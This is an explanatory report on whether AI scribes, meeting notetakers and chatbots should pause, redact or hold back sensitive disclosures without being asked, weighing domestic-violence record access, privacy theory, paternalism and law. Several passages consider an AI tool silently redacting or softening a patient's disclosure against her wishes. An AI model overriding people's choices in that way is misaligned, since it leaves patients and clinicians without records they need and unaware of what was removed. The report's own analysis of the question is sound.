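# Should AI assistants hold back at sensitive moments without being asked?

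## What it means for an assistant to hold back unasked

An AI assistant holds back unasked if, at a sensitive moment, it limits what it records, keeps, repeats or passes on without being told to at the time. A sensitive moment is a stretch of conversation in which someone reveals something that could harm them if the wrong person learned it, such as abuse, an illness or their immigration status. AI tools now take part in many conversations that people once had in private, and any of these tools will eventually encounter such a moment. AI scribes record consultations between professionals and their patients or clients and draft the written notes. AI notetakers record, transcribe and summarise meetings. Chatbots answer people who type or speak to them, and some store information from one chat for use in later ones.

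### The clinic example

During a visit recorded by an AI scribe, a patient tells her doctor that her partner hits her. The scribe drafts a note, the doctor approves it, and the note goes into a medical record that the patient can open on her phone. Her partner can open it too, either through proxy access (permission to read another person's medical record online, usually given to a parent, partner or carer) or by making her log in while he watches. The rest of this report refers to this case as the clinic example.

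General practices in England must let patients with online accounts see new entries in their records, and NHS England, the national health service body, warns practices that abusers can force patients to share what they see. Blease, Torous and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, surveyed 400 general practitioners. One recalled that a patient's partner had got into her record, which listed the domestic violence she had disclosed. That case did not involve an AI scribe, and one recalled case cannot show how often this happens. The doctors' union, the BMA (2024), has raised the same concern jointly with the domestic abuse charity Refuge and 20 other organisations.

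People can also read someone else's account without formal permission. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*, an article on American patient portals, cites an estimate that guardians use as many as 76% of adolescents' accounts. Yet 10% or fewer of adolescents with an account had a proxy account set up for a parent, so many parents seem to log in as the child.

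An AI scribe drafts the note from the whole conversation, so the doctor has to notice what to take out afterwards instead of choosing what to put in while typing. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the professional responsible for that check every time.

### Listener, partner, keeper of memories

The scribe in the clinic example is a listener, meaning that it processes a conversation between other people. In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, a survey of such tools, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) point out that a listener has to infer what its user wants without being able to ask. It also serves one person while recording several. The doctor chose the scribe and will use the note, but the patient carries the risk. Some listeners, including many AI notetakers, only process a recording uploaded after the event, when it is too late to pause anything.

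A person using a chatbot is talking to it directly, so it can ask what they would like done with what they have just said, though it may not. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One participant said that an assistant, unlike a person, "doesn't ask questions about it", so it knew only what they had volunteered about their disability.

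Many chatbots also store what someone says in one conversation and use it in later ones. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed this because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But chatbots also brought up stored facts when they were not relevant. One participant asked for somewhere to eat with a friend, and the chatbot said the place did not fit a diet mentioned in a different chat. Users often have little control over what chatbots store. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked and that 35% of the users had health information stored.

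Suppose the patient had confided in a chatbot at home instead of in her doctor. There would be no medical note for her partner to read. But if the chatbot stored what she said, and he later used the same tablet to plan a weekend away, its answers to him might draw on it.

### The acts, and which of them can be undone

A tool that tries to hold back can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm (false positive) occurs when it treats an ordinary moment as sensitive, as when a patient explains a bruise from her judo class and the scribe stops recording. A miss (false negative) occurs when it fails to recognise a sensitive moment, and the sentence about the partner goes into the note like any other. Zhu and Callison-Burch regard false positives as inevitable in a tool that makes unrequested suggestions, so they recommend that users be able to dismiss a suggestion easily and reverse an action they accepted.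 Some ways of holding back are much easier to dismiss or reverse than others.

| Act | What the tool does | What is lost if the tool is wrong | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops recording or transcribing for a time | Everything people said in the meantime | No; the doctor can only rewrite the missing part from memory |
| Redact | Removes or masks part of an existing record | The hidden part, for readers who needed it | Yes, if a full copy survives; no, if the tool deleted the only one |
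| Decline to remember | Leaves something out of the store that later conversations draw on | The person's time, since they must say it again | Yes, by repeating it, provided they notice the gap |
| Hold for review | Keeps a recording or summary from going out until a person decides what to do with it | Time, for anyone waiting for it | Yes, by releasing it |
| Flag to a particular person | Marks the moment for that person's attention | Their time, and the speaker's secret if they should not have known | Only in part; they can dismiss the flag but cannot unlearn what it told them |

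The pause is the hardest of these to undo. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how AI scribes work, explains why. A microphone and its device turn sound into numbers, speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. Each stage uses only the output of the previous one, so later stages cannot recover speech that the device never captured.

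Gaps in a note are also hard to see. Kuhn cites a test of five scribes on 14 simulated visits, in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors, and observes that a draft may not show what is missing. Those omissions were accidental, but a doctor checking the note after an automatic pause would face the same difficulty unless the tool marked the gap. Kuhn does advise clinicians to pause the scribe when part of a visit should be kept from it, but a clinician who does so knows there is something to write up by hand.

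An AI scribe can recognise a disclosure only from words it has already picked up, so by the time it pauses, the sentence about the partner is in the recording. Pausing keeps out only the details that follow, so the tool would also have to redact the disclosure itself.

Redaction often hides information without deleting it. Under NHS England's *Redacting information for online record access*, practice staff tag an entry to hide it from the patient and anyone with proxy access, while clinicians can still see it. The tag covers a whole entry, so to hide one sentence the practice must hide the entire consultation. The patient does not learn that anything is missing. Hidden entries can also become visible by accident, because the electronic transfer strips out the tags when a patient moves to another practice, and the new practice has to check the record again. Deleting the sentence from an AI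 scribe's draft would be more drastic, particularly since NHS England allows organisations to delete the original recording and transcript once the professional has signed off the summary, which leaves no way to check what was said.

GP practices already use software to help redact patient records. It flags entries that may need hiding, but a member of staff decides whether to redact each one, and somebody still has to remember to do it. One GP quoted in *Primary care staff's views and experience of patients' online access* feared "absolutely disastrous consequences" from forgetting to redact. The staff in that study were describing a risk they foresaw but had not met, and a tool makes the same error when it misses an entry that should be hidden.

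### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why an entry might be hidden from the patient's own online account but left open to every clinician at the practice. In her view, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. She set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to address surveillance in public places, where older theories of privacy had little to offer.

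*Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007) breaks each such norm into three parts: the type of information; the actors, who are the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about); and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion. A change in any of these can make a proper flow improper. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that a physician may share their details with a specialist, but would be shocked if the physician sold those details to a marketing company.

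In the clinic example, the patient is the sender during the consultation, the doctor is the recipient, and the principle is confidentiality. The patient and her partner are both subjects. Once the note appears online, the practice is the sender, the recipient is anyone who can open the account, and the principle is automatic release. The type of information is the same, but a sentence the doctor needed to hear could now get the patient hurt.

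A tool that holds back is hard to design. A scribe that searches speech for mentions of violence detects only the type of information, but the danger depends on who can read the record, and the audio may not reveal who that is.

The theory is also a reason not to simply leave the disclosure out. Nissenbaum connects a setting's norms to its purposes. Medicine, for example, has confidentiality partly because people with a stigmatised condition might otherwise stay away. Treating an abused patient well may also depend on the next doctor knowing about the abuse. Under BSW ICB's *Guidance on recording of domestic violence* (2021), which covers practices around Bath, Swindon and Wiltshire, staff therefore record the disclosure in the victim's own words and hide the consultation from online access. They do the same in the records of any children in the household, but write nothing in the perpetrator's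 record. The guidance thus treats the same disclosure differently depending on whose record it would enter, which makes it much more precise than a rule about sensitive topics.

But clinicians do not all follow the same norm. *Juggling confidentiality and safety* quotes one GP who would leave violence out of the record if the patient insisted and no children were affected, and another who would document it regardless, reasoning that the record belongs to the health service. A tool built to respect "the norms of the consulting room" would have to follow one GP's norm or the other's.

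Nissenbaum concedes some force to the charge that her theory is conservative, since it measures new practices against old ones. She replies that a broken norm calls for a closer look but does not settle the matter. That reply works best where the old norms are firm, as in medical confidentiality, which has developed over centuries. Norms for talking to a chatbot have had far less time to form. Six of the 12 people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed saw the assistant as a nonjudgmental helper and found it easier to confide in than people. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the chats, and disclosed less than they would to someone they trusted. The two groups applied different norms, both sensible, to the same flow of information. The gap matters because so many researchers start from Nissenbaum's theory, which is now perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded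 scholars in law and computer science, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique.

### Holding back is not refusing to talk

Holding back concerns what happens to someone's words after they are said, so a tool can hold back and still discuss the subject. A chatbot that responds to a mention of violence with only a helpline number has in effect refused to talk, and it may still have saved the disclosure. If it helps the woman work out where she could stay that night and then leaves the exchange out of its memory, it has held back. The scribe in the clinic can pause for five minutes and still draft the rest of the note, including the blood pressure reading and the new prescription, while the doctor writes up the disclosure separately.

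*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) describes AI scribes as selecting and rearranging information, and notes that they leave small talk out of the draft by design. The dispute is over whether a tool should also select information with the speaker's safety in mind, and on whose authority.

There are roughly four positions on whether an assistant should hold back unasked. The first is that it should, because a person in the middle of a disclosure may be in no state to think about who will read the record. The second is that it should wait to be asked, because the people in the conversation are better placed than software to decide what happens to their words. The third is a compromise in which the assistant detects the sensitive moment and asks a person to decide. The fourth is to keep the assistant out of such settings, so that it records nothing.

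Existing rules tend towards the last of these, or leave the choice to the professional. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a Californian health system where staff may not use the scribe for care involving abortion, contraception, fertility or gender, and must stop the recording if one of these subjects comes up. NHS England asks professionals to judge for themselves whether a scribe is appropriate in a highly sensitive conversation. A person may also take different positions on different acts. Someone could accept a scribe holding a note for review unasked but object to its pausing unasked, because a doctor can release a held note but cannot recover unrecorded speech.

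## The case for acting without being asked

The case for holding back unasked rests on how little the people in a conversation can do about a recording at the moment of a disclosure. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People often disclose something sensitive without having planned to, so nobody has switched the tool off beforehand.
2. The person disclosing is often the one least able to ask for a pause.
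3. The professional could step in, but is rightly attending to the person and not to the software.
4. The recording exists from the moment the tool makes it, and other people may get hold of it before anyone thinks of removing anything.
5. A safeguard that works only on request will therefore tend to fail in the conversations that most need it, so the tool should hold back without a request.

Everyday advice about AI notetakers tends to assume that people can predict when a conversation will turn delicate. An article on meeting etiquette in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) suggests turning the notetaker off at the end of a meeting, when the talk moves to more delicate topics. That would work for a manager with a pay dispute on the agenda, but not for a patient who books an appointment about headaches and finds herself talking about her husband ten minutes in.

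A patient may not think about the recording at all. Ursin and Salloch point out that patients in an emergency can be too distressed or disoriented to give meaningful consent, and withdrawing consent takes at least as much presence of mind. Patients who do think of it may not want to make a fuss. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 clinicians at a large New York health centre, and one physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Other patients do not know there is anything to refuse. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, only 63% of the 141 who used a scribe said they routinely asked for consent. In a Dutch study, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) found that most patients did not notice the microphone.

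The doctor could switch off an AI scribe at a sensitive moment but may forget, because scribes exist largely so that doctors can stop thinking about the record and look at the patient. Some of the Dutch GPs occasionally forgot to switch the scribe on, particularly in urgent or complex cases. It seems at least as easy to forget to switch it off halfway through a visit, since no routine prompts a doctor to do so.

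Meanwhile, the recording already exists. The New York Times' *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026) describes corporate lawyers' worry that notetakers preserve jokes, offhand comments and quickly corrected statements, which the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand. Of the 103 patients Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 80 wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One physician in the study was uncomfortable to learn that the recorded data could be stored for up to a year.

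### Does recording change what people say?

People who know a tool is recording may also decide not to disclose anything, which leaves no information to protect or for the doctor to act on.

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, by Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), is the closest look at this in family medicine. Between September and November 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used AI scribes. They also shadowed five of them in clinic for up to four hours and had the other 12 walk through how they typically used the scribe. Seven of the doctors described patients whose openness seemed to depend on whether the scribe was running, even when those patients had agreed to it.

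One doctor recalled a patient who first consented to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off. The doctor said such requests usually came when patients were in "a really vulnerable, stressful situation". Another doctor had a patient who did not want a very sensitive issue recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient minded somebody else forming an opinion of him. Some doctors did not mention or use the scribe in appointments they expected to be stressful.

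These patients did manage to ask, which counts slightly against the claim that people in distress can't. But doctors can report only on patients who spoke up or visibly hesitated, and they could easily have missed one who simply said less. Huang and colleagues interviewed no patients, so their evidence on this point is mostly what doctors suspected. Fourteen of the 17 doctors were at least somewhat satisfied with their scribe, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated its faults.

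Huang and colleagues conclude from these accounts that consent may be better understood as "an ongoing negotiation across the encounter" than as a single agreement at the start. Many patients seem to hold a similar view. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed people waiting at a British fracture clinic, and 24 of 54 wanted the clinician to ask every time the AI was used. If consent works like this, a patient's agreement to be recorded discussing her headaches does not settle whether the scribe should keep what she says about her husband ten minutes later.

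That doesn't mean the scribe should settle the matter, because a tool that pauses by itself takes the decision away from the two parties who should negotiate it. For patients' own disclosures, Huang and colleagues recommend a pause control that everyone can see and a clear sign of whether the scribe is recording, which leave the decision to people.

Patients gave mixed answers. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 35.0% said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% when discussing sexual health and 51.5% when discussing illicit activity. The survey combined questions about real visits with hypothetical scenarios, so these figures partly reflect how people expect to behave. At the fracture clinic, 16 of 54 respondents said they would be less open with an AI listening, and 24 disagreed. Only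 six said they understood such tools very well.

The Dutch evidence points the other way. Van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed 48 patients after visits in which the GP could use a scribe. Most thought the scribe might be a barrier for somebody discussing domestic violence, addiction or mental health, but most also said they felt no such barrier themselves. Questionnaires from before and after the scribe's introduction showed no difference in how patients rated communication.

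These results are easier to reconcile than they look. If a few patients kept quiet about violence, the average over several hundred ordinary consultations would hardly change, and those patients might not volunteer for an interview about it. Patients who never noticed the microphone had no reason to hold back. UTHealth Houston's *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?* points out that an organisation can measure how fast its notes are finished but cannot easily measure what patients never shared.

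The evidence outside medicine is similar. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes at an automotive engineering company, most of the 41 staff who answered would accept recording if the company deleted the files afterwards, while four said that recording inhibits open discussion. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes a diary by an author whose AI communication aid logged their speech for seven months. Within two weeks the author was avoiding words and phrases they would normally use. One person's diary proves little about anyone else, but it describes first-hand the self-censorship that the doctors in Toronto could only guess at.

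Some summaries of this research overstate its findings. Epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), a synopsis of a University of Edinburgh review, tells clinicians that "An AI scribe changes what patients tell you". According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), the review found only that patients *may* not feel comfortable raising substance use, domestic violence or mental health. Only 13 of the 27 articles reviewed were empirical, and the analysis of risks rests largely on editorials. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI scribes, is more careful and treats effects on communication between patients and clinicians as hypotheses to test. A fair reading is that recording probably leaves most conversations unchanged but makes a minority of people, who may well be those with the most to lose,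 more guarded about particular subjects.

### One doctor's pause

A doctor who writes online as drgigimagan (2026) gives the best description of a deliberate pause. The doctor sees Spanish-speaking patients, some of them undocumented, uses an AI scribe in roughly 80% of visits, and does not want to go back to typing everything. But some patients had begun to give shorter answers about matters such as their living situation. One patient who normally told the doctor everything glanced at the computer and moved on. A colleague noticed the same reticence and began using the scribe less.

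The doctor now pauses the scribe before any conversation that touches on immigration status, housing, partner violence or undocumented relatives, and tells the patient in Spanish that the tool will be off so they can talk in private. The doctor writes that patients "visibly relax".

This is one clinician's testimony, with no comparison group, and it depends on the doctor's reading of other people's faces. It is still plausible, and it is useful because it describes specifically how the pause works. The pause comes before the sensitive subject is raised, and a doctor the patient already knows announces the pause in the patient's own language. That reassurance might matter as much as whether the microphone is on.

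### People who never agreed to be recorded

A patient's undocumented relative is not in the room and cannot ask an AI scribe to leave them out of the notes. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors described stray material getting into their notes, including remarks about family members. One man mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and this was included in his note. Huang and colleagues point out that such people have not consented to being recorded, and they want scribes to flag incidental mentions of them to the doctor before adding anything to the record.

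I find no good answer to this from the position that a tool should wait to be asked.

The people present may have no reason to speak up for an absent cousin, so an assistant that holds back only when asked would leave the cousin unprotected. This may be the strongest argument for acting unasked.

Some designers would limit what an assistant captures before any sensitive moment arises. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) presents CONCORD, an assistant that captures only its own user's speech, because others nearby may not have agreed to be captured. This limit is built in, so the assistant does not have to recognise a sensitive moment. But CONCORD still captures what the user says about other people, which is how the cousin would get into the record.

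The interests of absent people also don't all deserve the same weight. In the clinic example, the violent partner never agreed to be recorded either, but his wish to keep his conduct out of the patient's record matters little compared with her need for care. A doctor also needs to know about a father's early heart attack, even though that is information about someone else. Flagging such mentions to the doctor accommodates these differences much better than deleting them automatically.

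### The note-taker who puts the pen down

Someone taking minutes by hand will usually stop writing, without being told, when a colleague breaks down in tears. Huang and colleagues note that physicians, too, were historically responsible for keeping asides and off-the-record exchanges out of the permanent record. Seen this way, a tool that holds back restores an older practice, whereas recording everything until someone objects is new. AI scribes already leave out small talk without being asked.

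The comparison has limits. When a person puts the pen down, the speaker can see it and ask for the point to be written down. The person also keeps listening to know when to start writing again, and software that did the same would still be listening too. A human scribe can ask what someone meant, which the AI scribes in Toronto could not do. But a human scribe is also one more stranger in the room, and Ursin and Salloch observe that replacing one with software can make an intimate examination more private.

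### Would an automatic pause do the same?

The example of the doctor who pauses the scribe in Spanish is evidence for having a person pause it. No published study appears to have tested whether an automatic pause makes people more willing to talk or leaves them safer afterwards.

The closest study, *PrivacEye* (2018), describes a head-mounted camera with a shutter that closes when software judges a scene to be private. A second camera tracks the wearer's eyes to help decide when to reopen the shutter. Seventeen people went through about 70 hours of their own footage and rated how appropriate a camera was. The system was right about 73% of the time when it had trained on other recordings from the same person. For people whose footage it had not trained on, it did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

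The researchers also interviewed 12 students about who should control the shutter. Five cited forgetfulness as a reason to make it automatic, which supports the argument above. But four wanted both automatic and manual control, and two wanted only manual control. The study did not measure whether the shutter changed how anybody spoke or behaved.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a test of a chatbot notice that appears, without the user requesting it, when someone tries to send a message containing a name, an address, a date of birth or a similar identifier. The message "My partner hits me" would not trigger the notice because it contains none of these.

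A scribe that waits for a disclosure before it pauses will also never get one from a patient who is afraid of the recording, because she holds back before she says anything. It could instead pause when the doctor asks whether she feels safe at home, but she would still have to notice the pause and believe that the recording had really stopped. UTHealth Houston suggests that knowing a recording can be paused may help some patients to talk, but somebody has to tell them beforehand.

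An automatic pause or redaction might do more for patients who have forgotten the scribe or, like most of the Dutch patients, never noticed it. They speak freely, so the danger to them comes from what is recorded, and a tool could reduce that danger without their knowing. For them, the case for acting depends on whether the tool can recognise a sensitive moment and whether the protection justifies leaving the next doctor with an incomplete record, rather than on whether recording inhibits anyone.

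## The case for waiting to be asked

The case for making an assistant wait to be asked rests on autonomy and on the value of the record. A patient who tells her doctor about violence may have decided that she wants it known, and a tool that removes her words from the record overrides that decision. It may also remove something that she, another doctor or a court will later need. Both arguments would apply even if the tool recognised sensitive moments perfectly.

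### Interfering with people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic objection to it, that society may force or pressure an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill argued partly that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. The patient in the clinic example knows whether her partner checks her phone and whether she is about to leave him, while the people who configured the AI scribe don't know either of these things.

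Mill made an exception for people who do not know they are in danger. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth it, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. Mill did not apply this last rule to children, the delirious or anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

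An entry in a medical record is usually more like Mill's risky bridge, which suggests telling the patient who can read it and leaving the decision to her. But Mill made an exception for people too agitated to reflect fully, and a woman describing violence for the first time may well be in that state, so even *On Liberty* leaves some room for acting unasked.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave paternalism its standard modern definition. In *Paternalism* (1972), he used the term for interference with someone's liberty that is justified solely by that person's own good. Under his later encyclopedia entry, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it believes it will benefit them. Redacting the patient's disclosure without being asked meets all three conditions if she wanted it in the record. The paternalists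 here are the people at the vendor or health service who chose the setting, perhaps months earlier, for patients they would never meet.

The autonomy objection is much weaker when an assistant holds back to protect a third party. Leaving a patient's undocumented cousin out of the note is not paternalism towards the patient, because it is meant to protect the cousin. Mill's harm principle permits interference to prevent harm to others.

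Dworkin thought rational people might accept some paternalism as a kind of insurance against decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, or that they would make under great pressure. But he put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and required them to use the least restrictive means that would work. By that standard, it would be hard to justify deleting a sentence when holding the note for review would protect the patient equally well.

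Joel Feinberg drew the distinction that matters most for an AI scribe, between soft and hard paternalism. He called them weak and strong in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) and renamed them in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not really theirs, because they are acting under threat, do not know some crucial fact or are too distressed to think. Hard paternalism overrides voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that it deserved the name, and rejected hard paternalism. He also allowed a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and demanded clearer evidence of voluntariness when the harm would be grave or permanent.

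### The clinic example in two versions

Suppose first that the patient is thinking of leaving her partner and wants someone in authority to record the violence. The scribe leaves the sentence out of the draft, the doctor does not notice, and the patient goes home believing that evidence exists. If she knew her partner could open the record and had decided to take that risk, the omission is hard paternalism.

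She may not have known who could open the record. If so, she chose without knowing something she would care about a great deal, and Feinberg would allow someone to step in. But the obvious remedy is for the doctor to tell her who has access and offer to hide the entry from online view, as NHS guidance already allows. Silently redacting the entry would leave her uninformed and also remove the note.

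Suppose she does not want the violence recorded. If she says so, a tool that waits to be asked works as well for her as one that acts by itself. But if she says nothing, perhaps because she has forgotten the microphone or does not want to seem difficult, the waiting tool records it against her wishes. Respect for autonomy does not justify this, because her silence was not a decision to have it recorded.

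Her reluctance may not be entirely her own, either. If her partner has threatened her so that she won't tell anyone, her wish to keep the violence out of the notes is partly his. Feinberg treats a choice made under threat as less than fully voluntary. A tool that omitted violence from every record would protect some women from their partners, but it would also help some partners avoid the consequences of what they did.

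Two women can tell an assistant "my partner hits me" in exactly the same words and need different responses. An assistant that reacts to the disclosure alone will treat one of them wrongly, however accurately it detects disclosures. This suggests that it should not do anything irreversible based on the disclosure alone, though it doesn't prove that it should do nothing.

### Control after abuse

Services for abuse survivors have their own reason to leave the decision with the patient. The psychiatrist Judith Herman argued in *Trauma and Recovery* (1992) that abuse takes away a person's power over her own life, so recovery must begin by restoring it. She warned helpers against making decisions for a survivor, even when this seems to be in her immediate interest. The US government's mental health agency, SAMHSA, took a similar view in its 2014 guidance on trauma-informed care, which lists "empowerment,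 voice and choice" among six principles.

An advocate at a domestic violence service will typically set out the options and let the survivor choose. This is prudent as well as respectful, because she is the one who can predict what her partner will do if he finds a leaflet, a text message or a line in a medical record. An AI scribe that edits her account without telling her makes the choice for her, and even if the edit makes her safer, she doesn't know there was a choice to make.

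The principle is based more on clinical experience and professional agreement than on trials, and it is about how people behave. Equating a privacy setting with a controlling partner would be unfair. The principle is also just as strong an argument against recording her disclosure without asking.

Automatic silence may also mark a subject as shameful. If a scribe writes down a patient's asthma, bad knee and trouble sleeping, but stops when she mentions being hit, she may conclude that she should not have said it. *The Intimate Partner Violence Stigmatization Model and Barriers to Help Seeking* (Overstreet and Quinn, 2013) gives some reason to take this worry seriously, since it argues that victims who expect others to think less of them are less likely to seek help. An automatic pause might add to that expectation, but this is conjecture.

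How people take a pause probably depends largely on whether anyone explains it, since an unexplained one would be easier to misread. Doctors draw a curtain before an examination, and few patients take it as a judgement on their bodies. The doctor who pauses the scribe for Spanish-speaking patients tells them why.

### What a note can do later

Doctors rarely see all the signs of domestic violence at once. A patient may come in with headaches in March, a sprained wrist in June and insomnia in September, and see a different doctor each time. A note from March lets the doctor in September connect the visits. Without it, that doctor might suggest she bring her husband to the next appointment, or leave a message about her treatment on a phone he answers. She also has to decide again whether to tell someone.

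The best trial in this area shows how much a general practice can do once it knows about domestic violence. *Identification and Referral to Improve Safety (IRIS) of women experiencing domestic violence* (Feder et al., 2011) compared 24 English general practices that received training, prompts in their medical-records software and a direct route to a specialist advocate with 24 that did not. Over a year, the first group recorded 641 disclosures and referred 223 patients to advocacy services, while the second recorded 236 and referred 12. The trial introduced all these changes together, so it cannot show how much recording the disclosures contributed. But a prompt or a referral depends on somebody noting the problem, and a health service that counts recorded disclosures would find fewer if its scribes left them out.

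Notes can also help in court. *Documenting Domestic Violence* (Isaac and Enos, 2001), a report for the research arm of the US Justice Department, explains that medical records can corroborate a victim's account and help her obtain a protective order. In England, people who need legal aid for certain family cases must supply evidence of domestic abuse, which can be a letter from a health professional. A GP who writes that letter a year later will depend heavily on the notes.

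Many medical notes are too poor to help a patient's case. Isaac and Enos examined the charts of 86 abused women. The charts contained a photograph for only one of the 93 visits that involved an injury, and key passages were illegible in about a third of the visits they examined closely. They advised clinicians to put the patient's own words in quotation marks, to describe her injuries and demeanour, and to avoid phrases such as "patient alleges", which imply doubt. They did not measure how often better notes changed the outcome of a case.

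An AI scribe could improve on this record or make it worse. Its notes are always legible, and it has her exact words in the transcript, but its purpose is to summarise. "He put his hands round my neck on Sunday" is useful to a court in a way that "reports relationship difficulties" is not. A scribe designed to soften sensitive passages would tend to write the vaguer version, and if the health service has deleted the audio by the time a court needs it, nobody can recover her exact words.

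A record can also harm the person it describes. In a custody dispute, her partner's lawyer might use an entry about her drinking or depression to argue that she is an unfit mother. So the value of documentation is a much stronger reason to let her weigh how a record might help or hurt her than to record everything.

### Data protection and the duty to keep records

European data protection law supports both sides. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The same clause also requires the data to be adequate. A full transcript of a consultation probably contains more than a medical record needs, but a note that omits the cause of a patient's injuries is arguably inadequate.

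The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, sex life, ethnic origin and religion. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers medical care given under a duty of confidentiality. So the GDPR does not require a GP to get the patient's consent before writing about the violence in her notes.

These categories are a poor guide to sensitive moments. They don't include immigration status or being a victim of abuse, though the details of the abuse will often reveal something about the victim's health. What she says about her partner falls under separate restrictions on criminal-offence data, which in Britain also cover alleged offences. A scribe that looked for the legal categories would react to a mention of a bruise from a judo class and might ignore a mention of an undocumented cousin.

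The GDPR's rule on data protection by default is the best legal argument against waiting to be asked. It requires organisations to set up their systems to process only the data needed for each purpose, without anyone having to ask. A vendor could hardly defend keeping audio forever by saying that no patient had objected. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* likewise warns companies that indefinite retention will be difficult to justify. But the rule is easier to apply to settings such as deletion dates than to a single sentence about a patient's partner, because the doctor may well need that sentence.

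Lawyers who advise on these tools generally leave the sentence-by-sentence decisions to people. In *AI Meeting Assistants*, Thomas and Pregasen (2026) recommend training employees to pause or disable recording for sensitive discussions.

Doctors' professional duties favour a fuller record. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires records to be clear, accurate and contemporaneous. Regulations for care providers in England also require each patient's record to be complete. A doctor who leaves something out at a patient's request can explain why, but if a scribe silently removes a disclosure from a draft she then signs, she is answerable for an omission she didn't choose.

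### American rules on withholding notes

Since 2021, federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have generally barred American doctors and hospitals from blocking access to electronic health information, so most patients can read their notes online soon after a visit. The rules make exceptions to prevent harm and protect privacy, and both are relevant to the clinic example.

The harm exception lets a clinician who has treated the patient withhold a note if the clinician judges that access to it would endanger her or someone else. If the note is the patient's own, the danger must usually be to life or physical safety, and the clinician may withhold no more than necessary. The privacy exception allows a provider, among other things, to honour a patient's request not to share information, if nobody improperly induced her to make it.

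One of these exceptions depends on a professional's judgement about a particular patient, and the relevant part of the other depends on the patient's own request. An AI scribe could alert the doctor that a note may need one of them, but its classification of the conversation would not satisfy either. Both exceptions concern access to existing information, so they do not settle what the doctor or the scribe should have put in the note.

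Separate laws govern whether anyone may make the recording. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not require a patient's consent for an AI scribe if the provider has a suitable contract with the vendor, according to The HIPAA Journal. Federal wiretap law generally allows recording if one party consents, and that party could be the doctor. Mayer Brown lists a dozen stricter states, including California, Florida and Illinois, where everyone in a private conversation must agree.

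### What the notetaker cases decided

In *Waninger v. Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services*, the best-known AI notetaker case of 2026, an environmental scientist is suing the New Jersey company that dismissed her. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* points out that the complaint gives only her side, and that no court has ruled on whether it is true.

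According to the complaint, three company representatives met Lindsay Waninger by video in February 2025 and told her that things were not "working out". After she left the call, they discussed her replacement, who would be "hopefully a relatively strapping young man". The company's notetaker, Fireflies.ai, then emailed her a link to a transcript that included this conversation. In August 2026 she sued for gender discrimination.

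Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) observes that there would have been no lawsuit without the email and, more importantly, none without the remark. Other lawyers offer employers practical advice. The Employer Handbook recommends keeping notetakers out of termination meetings, and Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) suggests disabling automatic sharing.

This is reasonable advice to employers, but it would have left Waninger without her main evidence. The managers' conversation was also a sensitive moment, since it could harm them if the wrong person read it. If the notetaker had held the transcript for review, the managers could have cut the remark before she saw it. The example shows that holding back protects anyone with something to hide, including people who shouldn't be able to hide it. A designer could try to exclude wrongdoers from this protection,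 but the tool would then have to work out who was in the wrong.

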